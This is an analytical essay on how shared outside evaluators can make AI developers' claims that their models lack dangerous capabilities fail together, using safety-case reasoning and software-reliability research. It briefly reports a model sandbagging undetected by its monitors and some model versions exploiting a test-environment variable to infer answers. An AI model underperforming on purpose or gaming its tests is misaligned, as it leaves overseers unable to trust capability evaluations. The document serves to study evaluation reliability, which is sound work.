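# Shared Evaluators and Correlated Failure in AI Developers' Claims That Their Models Lack Dangerous Capabilities

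## What an inability claim rests on, and two ways several can fail together

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could lead to serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, making biological or chemical weapons, or automating AI research. If the tests show too little ability, the developer can defend the release with an inability claim alone, which is a claim that the model is not capable enough to cause a given serious harm, even if someone tries to use it that way. A few outside bodies supply or run part of the testing, often for several developers, so rival companies' claims about different models can depend on the same testers, questions and methods.

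Inability claims are used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers took an interest. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what one could look like for a model that is too weak to help with cyberattacks. Three of the seven authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and four from UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement. The paper distinguishes inability from two other grounds for calling a model safe. A control argument relies on safeguards to block a harmful ability, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the model to behave well even though it could do harm. Inability was the simplest of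 the three to argue, and in 2024 developers relied on it most, whether or not they stated the argument explicitly.

### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from a harm scenario, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. No developer can test every scenario, so Goemans and colleagues tell developers to pick the easiest ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. A model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. This reasoning covers only familiar kinds of attack. For attacks unlike any seen before, the template relies on monitoring how people use the model after release and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could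 happen faster than monitoring can catch it.

The evaluator then has to turn the scenario into something measurable. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and nobody can test either on a working power station. The evaluator instead uses proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. A proxy is good enough for an inability claim if failing it implies that the model would also fail to help a real attacker.

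A score means little without a cut-off. To set one, the evaluator needs to know how well the non-expert would do on the same tasks with only an internet search, and how well a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill level up, would do. If the model raises the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the claim fails. The cut-off is a proxy for a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a different safety argument.

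The claim also rests on the test itself and on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget, fine-tuning or removal of refusals. A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the evaluator made a weak effort, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results and safeguards released with that model in September, reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed it to evade them.

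The last step is a result well below the cut-off. The template relies on this margin and a conservative cut-off to allow for two possibilities that testing cannot rule out. Outsiders may find better prompts and tools after release and keep them private, and a hostile state may be able to fine-tune the model on a collection of software flaws that the evaluator has never seen.

The conclusion holds only if every one of these steps holds. Ability is much easier to show. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has shown that it can, however poor the test, but a failure to break in shows inability only if the scenario, the proxy, the cut-off and the elicitation were all sound. OpenAI accordingly describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. The template records possible points of failure as "defeaters", but it provides no evidence for some assumptions, including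 that weak effort and sandbagging are the only ways to underestimate a model.

Outside bodies can be involved in nearly every step. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a developer cite authoritative third parties to justify its choice of scenarios and have outsiders validate its tasks, since a company under commercial pressure might choose tasks its model does badly on. They also recommend following published elicitation guidelines and submitting the transcripts to independent review. Each of these measures strengthens a single safety case. But when several developers use the same reviewer, guideline or task set, their cases share a part, and the template has no step for checking this because it considers one developer at a time.

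### The outside evaluators

A shared evaluator is an outside body whose findings support the capability claims of more than one developer. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's frontier AI testing centre, are public institutes. METR is a nonprofit that studies how far models can carry out long tasks and AI research on their own. Other evaluators specialise in one field. OpenAI describes SecureBio as a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular as a security laboratory that measures models' potential for offensive cyber misuse. Some firms, such as the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, mainly develop tests that developers run themselves.

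Developers still do most of the evaluation work themselves. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, that it ran the majority of evaluations in-house. An outside body can therefore have more influence than its own test runs suggest, because a developer may run that body's questions itself and judge the scores against that body's human baselines.

### Which claims survive in late 2026

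Anthropic and OpenAI both released successors to their September models in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's release, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the company had kept its remaining inability claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ratings in which OpenAI gives up one more inability claim.

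| Developer | Capability threshold | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons | Gave up the inability claim, as a precaution |
| Anthropic | CB-2: replacing rare experts in making novel weapons | Maintains it |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Maintains it, against criticism |
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Gave it up, as a precaution |
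| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Maintains it |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Gave it up for GPT-6 Astra in September |
| OpenAI | High, AI self-improvement | Gave it up for GPT-6.2 Astra in November; maintains it for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol |

The evidence for Google is older. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds mitigations. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level. Google's claims about its models at the end of 2026 may differ.

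Developers abandoned these claims for different reasons. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, so it treats its strongest models as if they do. OpenAI also applies its High level in biology, which concerns help to novices, as a precaution. On cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level, and within a month it had positive evidence that Astra met it. Once a developer gives up an inability claim for either reason, its argument for release has to rest on safeguards such as classifiers, monitoring and restricted access.

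The remaining claims concern rarer and more advanced abilities, and rest on less direct evidence. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The company treats the design of new pathogens as one of the bottlenecks, and tests for this ability with four prediction tasks. The scores below are the best from GPT-6 Astra or its helpful-only version, which lacks the trained refusals.

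| What the model has to predict | Cut-off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect the function of SHP2, a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear next as a bacterial virus and a plasmid evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

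Astra scored below every cut-off, which supports the claim to the extent that the tasks are good proxies. None of the tasks calls for a pathogen, and the virus in the last one infects only bacteria. OpenAI calls its cut-offs preliminary and used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set three of them. Astra fell only slightly short of the cut-off on the viral-shell task, though it did no better there than OpenAI's previous model, which scored 0.529.

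Anthropic bases its CB-2 claim mainly on expert judgement. Specialists who worked with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4. One exercise provided evidence against the claim. Teams of biologists, each with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and the graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario, but still concludes that weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch keep the model below CB-2. Five teams are too few to overturn that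 conclusion, but the exercise shows how much the claim depends on judgement.

Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 also includes a viral-shell prediction task from Dyno Therapeutics, which also developed OpenAI's. If biologists showed that success at such predictions is weak evidence of the ability to design a pathogen, both companies would lose a piece of evidence at once, though neither claim rests on that piece alone.

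The claim about automated research is the most contested. Anthropic gave two reasons for it in September: it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In November Mowshowitz objected to the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central figure is just short of a doubling and the upper figure is well above it, so the claim has almost no margin on this criterion. The estimate does not measure whether the model can replace senior researchers, which is the second reason.

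### How several claims can fall at once

If two developers each claim that their model lacks a dangerous capability, and both claims fail in the same month, it matters a great deal why they failed.

One possibility is that both claims were false from the start because the models had the ability and a method common to both sets of tests failed to detect it. Each result would then be a false negative, a finding that a capability is absent when the model has it. The cause would be a shared blind spot, a capability or condition that several evaluations miss for the same reason. Refusals show how this could happen. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent against a cut-off of 80. Much of the shortfall came from questions the model declined to answer, and when OpenAI counted those as successes the score rose to 90.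 Anthropic had the same problem and took several of its scores from a helpful-only version. Both companies knew to correct for refusals, but an evaluator that did not would underrate every developer's model, and the published scores would show no sign of the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault produces two or more failures, making them more likely to occur together than if they were independent.

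Several claims can also lose their support at once, when researchers discredit a test that several developers relied on or a shared evaluator becomes unavailable. The models are no more dangerous than before, and the claims may all still be true, but the developers can no longer show it. Small examples are common. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test in which a model designs DNA fragments to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model had used a variable name in the test environment to work out how many correct answers each question had. UK AISI ran short of time and could not complete part of its study of how easily overseers can monitor Astra. None of these problems undermined several companies' claims, but problems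 like them could if enough companies depended on the same test or evaluator.

The two failures endanger people in different ways. With a shared blind spot, developers release capable models under safeguards meant for weaker ones, and nobody has a reason to object until a better-equipped tester or an actual incident exposes the error. Lost support is visible at once, and a developer can respond as OpenAI did in August, by assuming the model may have reached any threshold that can't be ruled out. That takes time and money, but people are endangered only if the developer keeps the old conclusion after losing the evidence for it. A second evaluator using the same method would help if the first became unavailable, but it would share any blind spot in the method.

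Several claims can also fail together when the tests are sound. Competing models improve over the same months, so sound tests will show several of them crossing a threshold at about the same time. OpenAI's own evidence suggests that its cyber claim failed because its model had become more capable. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor there too, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. A working attack on an unknown flaw is hard to attribute to a faulty test. If a rival's model did the same a month later, both companies would have lost an inability claim even though their evaluators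 had tested the models correctly.

Actual cases can have mixed causes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped claiming that their strongest models cannot help novices make biological weapons. Both use SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, on which expert virologists average 22 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent and OpenAI's Astra 56, which looks like real progress in both models. But OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests at this level have become too easy to be informative, and Astra fell short on a third. OpenAI also acknowledges that further laboratory studies with human participants could change its conclusion. The companies seem to have dropped the novice-level claims partly because the models improved and partly because the tests could no longer support those claims.

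## Theory: how sharing an evaluator changes the odds of error

Suppose three developers each claim that their model lacks a dangerous capability that all three models have. Each relies on an outside evaluator that misses the capability one time in five. If they use separate evaluators whose errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. Now suppose the developers all use one evaluator, and whatever makes it miss the capability in one model makes it miss in the other two as well. The chance that it misses the capability in all three models is then 0.2, or 1 in 5, which is 25 times as high even though the evaluator is just as accurate on each model.

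Most real arrangements fall between these extremes. Two evaluators may employ different people but run the same test set, so they share some sources of error but not others. Engineers see common-cause failures in backup equipment, as when a single flood disables several reactor pumps. The nuclear industry led the work on such failures, beginning with guidance in a 1975 reactor safety study, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

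The simplest tool to come out of that work is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto choice for safety systems, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. It divides each component's failure probability, p, into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from a common cause, and the rest comes from faults peculiar to that component. When the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of software documentation, explains. The chance that all n components fail is then approximately

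βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If half of each evaluator's 0.2 miss probability comes from a common cause, β is 0.5. The common cause contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability that all three miss, and three separate misses contribute 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, for a total of about 0.101. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 only roughly halves the joint risk, which is still more than twelve times the 0.008 expected if the misses were independent. Even a β of 0.1 raises the risk to about 0.026.

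Adding evaluators also can't lower the joint risk below the common part. With β at 0.5, ten evaluators would miss together about as often as three, because extra evaluators reduce only the second term, which is already tiny. Lowering the joint risk further requires removing the common cause, for example by replacing the shared test set. The beta-factor model leaves out causes that affect only some of the evaluators, such as a software bug in a test environment that two of the three use.

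### When a better shared evaluator is worth having

These figures assume that a shared evaluator is as accurate as separate ones. But an evaluator that sees every developer's models may become better at finding capabilities than three evaluators that each see only one developer's. Suppose the shared evaluator misses a capability only 5 per cent of the time, but when it does, it misses it in all three models.

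| Arrangement | Expected number of missed models | Chance of missing at least one | Chance of missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent evaluators, each missing 20% | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| One shared evaluator, missing 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One shared evaluator, missing 5% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The better shared evaluator cuts the expected number of missed models from 0.6 to 0.15, but raises the chance of missing all three from 0.008 to 0.05. To match the independent evaluators' chance of missing all three, it would have to miss no more than 1 case in 125.

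Which column matters depends on the harm. If every wrongly cleared model adds its own damage, as when criminals use each of them for more fraud, the expected number is the right measure and the shared evaluator is clearly better. Its advantage is even larger when a single wrongly cleared model is enough for a catastrophe. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can go to whichever developer has the weakest safeguards, so the right measure is the chance of at least one miss, which sharing reduces from 0.488 to 0.05. Sharing would reduce this chance even without any gain in accuracy, because the misses would happen together instead of being spread over many occasions.

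The chance of missing the capability in all three models is the right measure if one correct finding would protect everybody. Finding the capability in one model gives the other developers a reason to re-examine theirs, so there is no warning only if every evaluator misses. Developers and governments might not act on a warning, however. Suppose a single miss is enough for a catastrophe unless another evaluator's finding leads to a correction in time. Three independent evaluators that each miss 20 per cent of the time are then safer than the shared evaluator that misses 5 per cent of the time only if warnings lead to timely corrections in more than about 91 per cent of cases. If the shared evaluator also misses 20 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

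Joint misses also matter more when harm grows faster than the number of wrongly cleared models. Three simultaneous waves of cyberattacks, for instance, would overwhelm the people who repair the damage. But the growth has to be steep to favor independent evaluators. If two wrongly cleared models do twice the harm of one, three would have to do about fourteen times the harm of one before independent evaluators were better than the more accurate shared one. The case against a shared evaluator is therefore weaker than it looks from the factor of 25, and it depends heavily on how much sharing improves accuracy.

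### Two reports on the same model

Dependence also affects how much a second opinion should reassure anyone. Suppose that half of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and that an evaluator gives a clean report to 20 per cent of the models that have it and 95 per cent of those that don't. That makes 100 mistaken clean reports and 475 correct ones, so a clean report lowers the probability that a model has the capability from 0.5 to 100/575, or about 0.17.

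A second evaluator with the same accuracy and independent errors would pass 20 of the 100 dangerous models and about 451 of the 475 harmless ones that the first evaluator passed. The probability that a model with two clean reports is dangerous is then 20 out of 471, or 0.04. If the second evaluator's result instead depends entirely on the same things as the first's, it passes the same 575 models, so the probability stays at 0.17 and the second report adds no information. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 0.11, and the second report lowers it by less than half as much as an independent report would.

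An independent second evaluator can also contradict the first. Of the models the first had passed, it would find the capability in 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise a false alarm on about 24 of the 475 harmless ones. A model that only the second evaluator flagged would therefore have a 0.77 probability of being dangerous, and its developer would have good reason to investigate. Fully dependent evaluators would never produce this disagreement. But adding an independent evaluator also raises the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless model from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

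Statisticians have a convenient summary for the case in which people average several opinions. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Four experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent experts. However many more experts join them, the number can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7. The formula suits numerical judgements, such as the biologists' ratings behind Anthropic's claim about novel weapons. If those biologists rely on the same literature or worked with the model in the same way, their number overstates the weight of the median. The formula is less suitable for rare joint misses, because two groups of evaluators can have the same correlation between pairs and still differ in how often everyone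 fails at once.

### Why evaluators who never communicate still err together

Research on software reliability shows that evaluators' errors can be correlated even when the evaluators share no staff, tests or software. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs, such as those for flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that versions from teams with no contact will still tend to fail on the same inputs, unless every input is equally hard.

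They illustrate the reasoning with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half of the time overall, and once the condition is fixed the tosses don't affect each other. But the chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 that independence would give. A tail on one coin suggests that the condition favours tails, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

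In the software version, the condition is the input and a tail is a failure. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Averaged over inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what the result would be if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Even programs that rarely fail can therefore have strongly dependent failures, if those failures are concentrated on the same hard inputs.

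The same argument applies with evaluators in place of programs and capabilities in place of inputs. Suppose that 80 per cent of dangerous capabilities are easy to find and an evaluator misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 20 per cent are hard to find and it misses 80 per cent of those. Its overall miss rate is still 0.2. If three models have the same capability and three unconnected evaluators test one model each, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 0.102. That is almost the same as for evaluators half of whose misses have a common cause, even though these three have nothing in common except the problem. A capability that appears only after days of work with specialised tools might be hard for every evaluator to find.

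*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives a small invented example in which the effect is much larger. A program picked at random fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but they do so about 370 times because the failures fall on a few hard inputs. Once one program has failed, the other has a 64 per cent chance of failing on the same input.

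Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a designer would need to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. They had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Under this distribution the designer needs seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding versions can make the vote less reliable, because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win on those inputs.

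The same danger arises if a developer or government goes by the majority of evaluators' reports. If most evaluators miss a capability, the one that finds it would be outvoted, and adding more evaluators would make this more likely. Treating a single well-documented finding as decisive avoids this but causes more false alarms.

### What deliberately different methods can do

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found a partial way out. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that all the teams work in broadly the same way, so that the same inputs are hard for each. If teams have to use different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. The chance that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is

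(average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance measures whether cases that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. It can be negative, in which case the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two kinds of capability occur equally often. Method A misses 5 per cent of the first kind and 35 per cent of the second, and method B does the reverse, so each method misses 20 per cent overall. If two evaluators test the same model with method A, they both miss a capability 6.25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. If one uses method A and the other uses method B, they both miss it 1.75 per cent of the time (5 per cent of 35 per cent). Replacing one of the two evaluators with an equally accurate one that works differently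 therefore cuts the joint miss rate by more than two-thirds.

An experiment on finding faults in railway-signalling programs gives these ideas some support. Finding faults resembles capability testing more closely than writing programs does. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from 27 computer science students who had read through the code and 36 who had tested the programs by running them. Both groups looked for the same eight planted faults in each of two programs. From the proportion of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated how many faults would remain after two searches.

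| Faults still undetected after | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people checking code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Combining the methods beat repeating either one in both programs, although checking was the better method on its own. In Program 2 the combination did better than it would have if the methods' misses had been independent, because the methods had opposite weaknesses. About 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of checkers missed one fault, while 78 per cent of checkers but only 28 per cent of testers missed another. In Program 1 the misses overlapped slightly. The participants were students and the faults were few, so the percentages don't transfer to AI. The diminishing return from repeating a method does transfer, because it follows mathematically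 whenever some faults are harder to find than others.

If two methods are equally good, using one of each is better than using either twice. But Littlewood and colleagues warn in their review that a second method can be so much weaker than the first that using the first twice would be safer, even though the two fail in quite different places. Two different mediocre methods can also beat two copies of the best one. A government choosing a second evaluator therefore needs to know both how good it is and what it tends to miss, and the latter is much harder to find out.

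Improvement can reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. AI evaluators that adopt one another's best elicitation methods could face the same trade-off. Each would miss less, but a larger share of what they still missed would be missed by all of them. The joint miss rate could still fall if the gain in accuracy were large enough.

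### Safety arguments with two legs

Lines of evidence can depend on each other through their underlying assumptions as well as through the tests. Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, called legs. The safety case for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had two legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

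Bloomfield and Littlewood separate two sources of doubt about a claim supported by one leg of an argument. Even if the leg's assumptions are true, its evidence may be too weak, which leaves a probability a that the claim is false. The assumptions also have a probability p of being false, in which case the claim is cautiously treated as false. The total doubt is then at most a(1 − p) + p. If a and p are both 0.1, the doubt is at most 0.19, so confidence in the claim is at least 81 per cent.

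More evidence of the same kind reduces a but not p. In one of their examples, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, which gives 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, as long as the tests resemble real use. An assessor who is only 99 per cent sure of that resemblance has about twice as much doubt. Inability claims have the same structure, because a thousand extra test questions can measure a model's score more precisely but cannot rule out weak elicitation or sandbagging.

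A second leg can help when assumptions are doubtful, because the claim still has support if only one leg's assumptions fail. How much it helps depends on r, the probability that both legs' assumptions are false. This r is a joint probability, unlike the correlation in the formula for effective opinions. If we cautiously assume that two sound legs support the claim no more than one does, the remaining doubt is at most a(1 − r) + r.

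| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 (as rare as under independence) | 89.1% |

Confidence in this calculation cannot exceed 90 per cent, so a second leg can remove nearly all the doubt about assumptions or none of it, depending on how well it is chosen. If two sound legs could instead make the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood think full independence is unlikely, because an assessor who discovers that one assumption was false has reason to suspect that the system is poorly understood. For an AI model, a set of automated tests and a session with human experts look like two legs, but both fail if they assume that the model is performing to the best of its ability and it is not.

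Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, did a fuller calculation for an argument with one leg of testing and one of verification, a proof that the software meets its specification. Testing needs a reliable way to judge whether each output is correct, and verification needs a correct specification. In one example, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Using both is well worthwhile because it reduces the doubt to 0.045, though the figure would be about 0.014 if the legs were independent in the simple sense that their doubts multiply.

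In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, adding a successful verification to a clean test record lowered confidence in the claim. About 10,000 tests without a failure had raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.9996. The verification alone would have raised it to 0.966, but adding it to the tests reduced confidence to 0.967. The assessor initially believed that few programs would pass verification against a correct specification, while any program would pass against a faulty one. Passing therefore suggested that the specification was faulty, and because the assessor expected specification and test judgements to be wrong together, it also weakened the evidence from the tests. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, but the example is still a useful caution for AI evaluation, where a surprisingly clean result from a model that is strong in every related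 field may be evidence that something is wrong with the test.

### The missing measurement

All of these calculations depend on how strongly evaluators' errors are correlated, and nobody has that number for AI evaluators. In the opening example, moving β from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a joint miss from 0.008 to 0.2, and the mathematics doesn't determine which value is right. Littlewood and colleagues conclude in their review that engineers have to measure the dependence between software versions rather than assume there is none. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already rejected independence for separately written programs in an experiment. But dependence is hard to measure in practice, because the difficulty of an input is an average over many programs, and outside experiments few projects build more than two or three. AI evaluation has a similar problem, because few organisations are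 able to test frontier models.

Even the probabilities for a single claim are hard to estimate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues, with only seven components. If the components are independent and all of them have to hold, a developer would have to be 99.3 per cent sure of each one to be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach that level, and suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might lower it. To estimate the components' probabilities, they had language models act as a panel of experts. Such a panel needs its own correction for dependence, since experts played by the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

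To measure the correlation directly, several evaluators would have to test the same models for the same capabilities, and researchers would then need a reliable way to establish what each model could do. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a miss usually comes to light when someone else finds the capability, so cases that every evaluator missed are the least likely to be recorded. An estimate based on known misses would omit many of these cases and make the evaluators look more independent than they are.

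## Evidence from software, credit ratings and pollution audits

In some fields, researchers can find out afterwards which testers were wrong, and so can measure how often the testers' errors coincide. That figure is missing for AI evaluators, and the nearest substitute comes from engineers, economists and regulators in those other fields.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the project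 with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times the predicted number and 100 standard deviations above it. At least three programs failed on more than half of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

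The students' shared classrooms don't explain this. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered an angle of zero but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

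Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake made each of the four programs containing it fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. Comparing written descriptions of two evaluators' methods may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will miss the same capabilities.

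The *Reply* responded to criticism from Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students. Avizienis had helped propose the technique of running several versions of a program and taking a vote. The four critics objected that the programmers were students working casually, that 200 tests were far too few, and that the task was too small to allow really different solutions. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and said they had found few identical errors in their own experiments.

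Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The students' programs failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, a lower rate than any the critics had published for their own programs. Knight and Leveson conceded that all the university experiments, including the critics', used students and small programs. The critics had also given their programmers specifications that prescribed much of the design, which left less room for diversity. Most importantly, the critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, on 20 programs developed by a process close to the critics' own, and also rejected independence. This settles the narrow claim that Knight and Leveson made, though they said themselves that the result might not extend to other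 programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI systems (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 69 combinations of 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry check.

| | Students, 1986 | AI systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
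| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

The AI systems' most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the language often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different coding tools and had each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues note that the models may have shared much of their training data. The study used only one task and ran each combination once, so the exact counts would probably change in a repeat.

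Voting helped in both experiments despite the shared failures. Among the students' programs, it cut the failure rate to about a seventeenth, although it would have cut it to about one failure per million inputs if the programs had failed independently. The gain in 2026 was smaller than it looks because one program failed 10,469 times and the others usually outvoted it. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a vote of three. None of the tested programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so anyone who had known beforehand that Codex was the best tool would have done better to use it alone.

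The important result for AI evaluation is that the dependence Eckhardt and Lee derived in theory also appears in practice. The factor of ten does not carry over, because it reflects how rarely the students' programs failed. Chance alone would hardly ever have made two fail together, so a small amount of dependence greatly increased the rate of joint failure. When one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input only about 2 per cent of the time. If two evaluators each miss one capability in five, even complete dependence raises the chance that both miss a given capability only from 4 to 20 per cent, a factor of five.

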